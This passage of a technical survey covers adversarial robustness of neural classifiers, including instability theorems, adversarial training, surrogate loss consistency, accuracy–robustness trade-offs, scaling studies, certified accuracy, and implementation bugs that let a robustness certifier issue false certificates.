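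Given $M$ examples, the unstable network is unstable at no fewer than $(1/2-q)M$ of them, rounded down, with probability at least $1-e^{-2q^2M}$. For $M=1000$ and $q=0.1$, this means at least 400 examples, with at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of fewer. A random perturbation from a small ball changes the answer at any given one of these examples with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$, and a single random perturbation changes the answers at $m$ of them at once with probability at least $1-m/2^n$.

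These numbers can be explained by an unstable network that outputs 1 on the cube where every coordinate lies between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, and 0 outside it. Suppose about half of the data lie at the corners of the cube. The network classifies them correctly because the cube includes its boundary. But near each corner, the cube fills only one of the $2^n$ surrounding orthants, so almost every small move from the corner leaves the cube and changes the output to 0. The stable network uses a slightly larger cube.

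Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues emphasize that the weights of the two networks can be arbitrarily close. This is less surprising than it sounds, because multiplying all the first-layer weights and biases by a tiny number shrinks the difference between the two networks without changing the signs of the scores. The relative difference between their biases stays the same.

The networks have the same loss because it is computed from only the final 0 or 1. At the corners, the score before that step is 0, so cross-entropy applied to the score would be 0.693 for each such example, the same as for a 50% prediction. Training on cross-entropy would therefore tend to move the boundary away from the corners. Testing with random noise would also reveal the problem immediately, whereas random noise seldom finds the adversarial examples of image classifiers.

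The theorem also describes instability that is harder to detect. On some other distributions, the stable network is robust at all $M$ examples with probability $(1-k/2^{n+1})^M$, but unstable at a future input with probability $k/2^{n+1}$. For $k=1$ and $n=30$ inputs, there is a 99.95% chance that a million test examples reveal no instability, while about one future input in two billion is unstable. This low probability makes the instability both hard to find and rare in ordinary use. It is a danger mainly when someone can search for the unstable inputs, or when even one failure is too many.

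### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

A robust classifier may take too long to find from examples, even when it is small and easy to run. In 2019, Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn constructed a classification problem where an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier. But no efficient algorithm in the statistical-query model can learn a robust classifier for this problem, even for small perturbations. Algorithms in this model receive only averages over the data, each with a small error, which is roughly how gradient descent on large batches uses examples.

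A simpler example than theirs, based on a similar idea, shows how this can happen. Let an input consist of 1,000 random bits, written as 1 or −1, and one extra number. The label is the product of the bits in a secret subset, with its sign flipped at random in 10% of cases. The extra number is 0.01 times the label. A classifier that uses only the extra number is always right, but a perturbation of 0.01 can set that number to 0, leaving the classifier no better than chance. A classifier built using the secret subset can round each bit to 1 or −1 and multiply the bits in that subset, which gives the right answer 90% of the time under every perturbation shorter than 1.

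A robust learner has to do clearly better than chance when the extra number is 0, so it must predict the label from the bits alone. This is the problem of learning parity with noise, which some cryptographic schemes rely on. If there were no noise, about 1,000 examples would give linear equations that a computer could solve in moments. The same method works on noisy data only if none of the 1,000 labels is reversed, which happens about once in $6\times10^{45}$ attempts. Better methods exist, but the running time of all known ones still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

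Even without noise, averages don't help find the right subset, because for random bits the product over any wrong subset has zero correlation with the product over the right one. A guess that includes 499 of the 500 correct bits looks no better than a random guess, so gradient descent gets no signal toward the right subset until it has already found it. It can instead lower the average loss by using the extra number, which works perfectly but is fragile.

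The example hides its robust feature the way a cipher hides a message, and photographs probably do not hide theirs this way. But anyone who knows the subset can easily compute the secret product, so the ability to run a robust classifier does not imply the ability to learn it from labelled examples in a reasonable time. The same caution applies to photographs, which human vision classifies robustly.

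## Training on the worst-case loss

The function with 100 narrow spikes has an average squared loss of 0.00033, so replacing it with a function that is 0 everywhere barely improves the ordinary training loss. If the loss is instead the worst case over perturbations of up to 0.005, the same replacement lowers it from 1 to 0, so training strongly favors removing the spikes. However, the worst-case loss is hard to compute, its usual differentiable substitutes can be misleading, and lowering it takes a great deal of data.

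### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

If a network has a worst-case squared loss of 0.0001, then by Markov's inequality, at most 1% of inputs have an allowed perturbation that causes an error above 0.1. This holds for every network with that loss, regardless of its architecture or how it was trained. Approximation under the worst-case loss therefore implies robustness, but approximation under the average loss does not.

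The lowest possible worst-case loss may be above zero, even without noise. If the target is $f(x)=x$ and perturbations can be as large as 0.05, an adversary can move both 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.45. The correct outputs differ by 0.1, so any function is off by at least 0.05 for one of the two.

The guarantee covers only the perturbations included in the loss. If training allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314, the corner pixel $x_2$ from the earlier example, which is black in every image, never gets brighter than 0.0314. Adding the unit $200\max(0,x_2-0.032)$ to a network therefore leaves the worst-case loss unchanged, but it raises the output by 1 when the pixel brightens by 0.037. The guarantee also doesn't cover rotations or large changes to a few pixels unless the designer includes them in the loss.

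Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, express the worst-case loss, for a continuous loss and a continuous function, as the largest average loss over all distributions that an adversary can create by moving each input by at most $r$ and leaving the labels unchanged. This adversary examines the finished network, a case that the theorem of Ceylan and Prömel does not cover.

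Liu and colleagues also bound the gap between the two losses. If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of output and $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, then

$$R(f)\le R_r(f)\le R(f)+KLr.$$

With absolute loss, $K=1$. For a 1-Lipschitz network with an average loss of 0.02 and $r=0.005$, the worst-case loss is at most 0.025. For the function with 100 spikes, the upper bound is about 1,000, which gives no information.

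### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve a min-max problem over the training examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

The usual method alternates between changing the inputs and changing the weights. For each example, it starts at a random point within the allowed range. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change beyond the limit. After repeating these steps several times, it adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the perturbed inputs.

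The inner search finds one allowed perturbation, whose loss cannot exceed the maximum over all allowed perturbations. As Brau and colleagues point out, training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a small lower bound does not guarantee a small maximum. A gradient search makes no progress on the flat stretches between the 100 spikes, so if it starts at the input itself, the measured worst-case loss is at most about 0.001, although the true value is 1. With 20 random starts per input, the search finds a spike for about 2% of inputs. Finding one for half of them takes almost 700 starts per input.

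Training can also lower the measured loss by making the search fail, for example by flattening the loss around the training inputs while errors remain a little farther away. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a new defence withstands known attacks and then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones.

The worst-case loss can rarely be calculated exactly, because proving that no perturbation changes a ReLU network's prediction is NP-complete. The alternative is to minimize an upper bound on it, computed from intervals or a Lipschitz constant. A small upper bound guarantees a small worst-case loss, but the bound may be far above the true value, and lowering it may reduce the network's accuracy.

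A network's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound on this share. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only inputs that are proved to meet this condition.

### Convex substitutes for the error rate

The 0-1 loss has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so training uses a substitute, called a surrogate loss. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the sign of a score $s$ give the prediction. Most surrogates have the form $\varphi(ys)$, where $\varphi$ is convex. For cross-entropy, $\varphi(t)=\log(1+e^{-t})$.

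Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe showed in 2006 that this substitution is sound for ordinary classification. If $\varphi$ is convex and has a negative slope at 0, bringing the average surrogate loss close enough to its minimum also brings the error rate close to its minimum. This property is called consistency. Laurent Meunier and colleagues found in 2022 that convex surrogates can be inconsistent when the loss is computed on perturbed inputs.

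A counterexample needs only one input coordinate. Let inputs be uniform between $-r$ and $r$, let a fair coin decide each label, and allow perturbations of up to $r$. Every classifier is wrong at least half of the time, and one that always predicts the same label has a worst-case error rate of exactly 50%. For any score, convexity gives

$$\tfrac12\varphi(s)+\tfrac12\varphi(-s)\ge\varphi(0),$$

so the worst-case surrogate loss is at least $\varphi(0)$, which is 0.693 for cross-entropy.

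Now let the score be 0.01 everywhere except in a very narrow dip around 0, where it falls to −0.01. No input is farther than $r$ from 0, so an adversary can move every input either to the bottom of the dip or to a point outside it. This lets the adversary produce the wrong sign for either label, so the worst-case error rate is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is only $\log(1+e^{0.01})\approx0.698$. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum while the error rate stays at 100%. Without perturbations, this classifier is wrong half of the time, like every other classifier on these data, so the example does not contradict the result for ordinary classification.

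Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed determined which surrogates are consistent for every distribution under the worst-case loss. The lowest value of $\tfrac12\varphi(s)+\tfrac12\varphi(-s)$ has to be strictly below $\varphi(0)$. No convex function satisfies this, but the margin loss

$$\varphi(t)=\min\big(1,\max(0,1-t/\rho)\big)$$

does. At $s=\rho$ the average is $1/2$, while $\varphi(0)=1$. The drawback is that this loss is flat for negative $t$, so its gradient gives no direction for improving on misclassified inputs.

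Frank later connected the failure of convex surrogates to distributions with several essentially different optimal robust classifiers. In the counterexample, always predicting 1 and always predicting −1 are equally good. A convex surrogate still guarantees a low worst-case error rate if its worst-case loss gets close to zero. Whenever an allowed perturbation causes a wrong prediction, the cross-entropy is at least 0.693, so the worst-case error rate is at most the worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.693. A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.00693 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 1%. Convex surrogates can fail only when the worst-case loss stays high, as it must when classes overlap or when allowed perturbations can make examples from different classes identical.

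### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described data on which the classifier with the lowest average loss differs from the one with the lowest worst-case loss. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In one version of their example, the first input coordinate equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. The other $d$ coordinates are independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta=3/\sqrt d$. For $d=3072$, $\eta$ is 0.054, so each of these coordinates alone is a very weak predictor of $y$, but their average has the same sign as $y$ in 99.87% of cases.

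An adversary who can change every coordinate by $2\eta$, or about 0.108, can shift the mean of the weak coordinates from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No other classifier avoids this choice. After the attack, an input with label $y$ and a correct first coordinate has the same distribution as an unaltered input with label $-y$ and an incorrect first coordinate. These unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with a 1% error rate gets at least 80% of them right, so it also wrongly answers $-y$ for at least 80% of those attacked inputs. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%. In general, an error rate of $\alpha$ limits robust accuracy to $19\alpha$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents an informal theorem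 of this kind and notes that the features a robust classifier must ignore may be the ones that give excellent ordinary accuracy.

The main reply is that real classes are well separated. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least about 0.21 in some colour value. The standard attack changes each value by at most 0.031, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on those training images exists.

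This measurement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Among 50,000 random inputs with 3,072 weak coordinates each, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by about 3.8 in some coordinate, which is 35 times the allowed perturbation. Yet no classifier is both 99% accurate and robust on the whole distribution.

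*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) relies instead on human vision, which is both accurate and robust on most images. This is better evidence because it also applies to new images, but it covers only perturbations too small to mislead people.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, a paper that first appeared in November 2024, gives a condition for the conflict that does not depend on a special distribution. Its main inequality bounds the sum of the two losses from below by a measure of how much the function changes near typical inputs. For squared loss, a short argument gives

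$$R(f)+R_r(f)\ge\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is because if $f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta)$ are far apart, they cannot both be close to the same label. (Bahmani's more general method gives 1/3 instead of 1/2.) For classification, the error rate plus the worst-case error rate is at least the share of inputs within $r$ of a decision boundary. If that share is 30% and the error rate is 1%, the worst-case error rate is at least 29%.

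Each of these inequalities concerns a single function, so they imply a conflict only if every accurate function changes sharply near the data, which is also how Bahmani summarizes the result. If a gap separates the classes, an accurate classifier can keep its boundary inside the gap, and the inequalities imply no conflict.

In regression, by contrast, some conflict between average and worst-case loss is common because the correct output changes with the input. Suppose the target is the sum of 3,072 independent standard normal inputs, divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, and the labels have normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The true rule has an average squared loss of 0.01. If every input can change by up to 0.01, the rule's prediction can move by up to 0.55, and its worst-case loss is 0.41. Multiplying the prediction by 0.92 lowers the worst-case loss to 0.38 but raises the average loss to 0.016.

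Liu and colleagues also conclude that robustness can hurt accuracy, because their upper bound on the average loss of an adversarially trained network grows with the size of the perturbations. But a larger upper bound does not prove that accuracy falls.

### How much data and computation robustness takes

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when every colour value could change by up to 8/255. This figure is the accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses to compare defences, and is not proven to hold against all attacks. In 2026, Brau and colleagues still listed it as the best empirical result. They report that training used 300 million images from a generative model and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

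Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves that predict robustness from data and computation. The curves level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the 74% network needed. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates over nine powers of ten, and it holds only if nobody finds a more efficient method.

In a small study, they then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer showed the original class. The assumption that perturbations preserve the label therefore seems to fail for some images at 8/255. This could explain why robust accuracy would stop near 90%, but not why the best network reaches only 74%.

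To separate the effect of data from that of computation, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points for perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less. The gains from more data cannot continue at that rate indefinitely, and on MNIST they shrank as accuracy approached 100%.

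They also prove that some problems require an enormous amount of data for robustness but almost none for accuracy. The construction resembles the grid of Li and colleagues, in which a faint last coordinate reveals an otherwise arbitrary label, but it limits the number of examples instead of the size of the network. For 50,000 examples, 23 coordinates per input are enough. The first 22 are each randomly 1 or −1, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and the examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible labellings, any learner's robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

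CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them:

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| First 16 | about 72% | about 43% |
| All except the first 512 | about 2% | about 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | about 39% |

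Ordinary networks get much of their information from the faint components, which small perturbations can overwhelm. When the images contained only the first 16 components and those from 513 onwards, an ordinary network classified 86% of test images correctly, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 35%.

These experiments support Prach and Lampert's view that the main difficulty is generalization, not too little capacity. After 3,000 passes through the data, a 1-Lipschitz network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. Prach and Lampert also built a single architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the training loss. They caution that larger datasets would also need larger networks.

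General guarantees about how much data this training needs are very pessimistic. For target functions with bounded slopes and $d$ inputs, Liu and colleagues prove that the excess worst-case loss after training on $n$ examples is at most on the order of $n^{-1/(2d+3)}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With only ten inputs, halving this bound takes about eight million times as much data.

### Proven accuracy

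*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest proven accuracies for 1-Lipschitz networks. Its network multiplies by orthogonal matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, and shifts parts of the image representation by one position instead of using ordinary convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The activation takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. No layer can increase distances, so the network is 1-Lipschitz and its margin gives a certificate.

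The table shows their proven accuracy for perturbations up to the stated Euclidean length:

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated training images | No perturbation | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
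| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Without generated images, the larger CIFAR-10 network was less robust at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to the small dataset, which fits Prach and Lampert's findings.

On ImageNet, which has far more images and classes, a network with two billion parameters had a proven accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. The best earlier network in their comparison had 40.7%, but unlike theirs, it used generated images. For a radius of 1, they trained a separate network, whose proven accuracy was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for a much smaller earlier network. Training for the larger radius lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 57.0% to 41.0%. So training for robustness still lowers accuracy in practice, even if an accurate and robust classifier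 exists.

These radii are small. A Euclidean length of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 0.65 of a brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255, as Bartoldson and colleagues allow, produces a perturbation of length 1.74, about twelve times as long. The proven accuracy of 81.7% therefore cannot be compared directly with their 74% accuracy under attack. In 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues reported a proven accuracy of about 40% for changes of up to 8/255 per value.

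Averaging predictions over random noise gives higher certified accuracies on ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported 71% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, about three and a half times 36/255. But *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports that about 0.1% of this method's certificates are usually false, and that it uses up to 100,000 noisy copies of each input. The paper presents its own method, GloRo, as a faster alternative with a deterministic guarantee.

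### False certificates

GloRo's guarantee depends on code that contained serious errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three ways to make GloRo's published implementation issue false certificates.

For the first, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This left the function essentially unchanged, but a bug made the program compute far too small a Lipschitz constant, and therefore far too large a radius. As a result, the program certified 98.42% of the test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

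The second error led to certification at every radius for any output whose scores were all equal, although the margin of such an output is 0. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to find an input that produces such an output, and Tobler and colleagues did so for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the third way, the weights are so small that the computed Lipschitz constant rounds to 0, and the certified radius has no limit.

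The theorem that turns a margin into a radius still holds despite these errors. Someone has to craft the weights or inputs to exploit them, but certificates are meant to hold against such a person, for instance someone who publishes a network and claims it is robust.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. Their program uses exact fractions and a method that never underestimates the Lipschitz constant. The proof does not cover some floating-point issues, because the network itself runs on rounded numbers. Testing a certifier on a few networks cannot replace a general proof. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) points out that a certifier may follow different steps for different architectures, so a proof for one does not carry over to the others.

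Low-precision training adds another source of error. Hu and colleagues train their networks with 16-bit numbers and update the orthogonal matrices approximately, restoring exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Small errors can compound because the layers' Lipschitz constants multiply. If rounding allowed each of 32 blocks to stretch distances by 0.2%, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.066 instead of 1, making its certified radii almost 7% too large.
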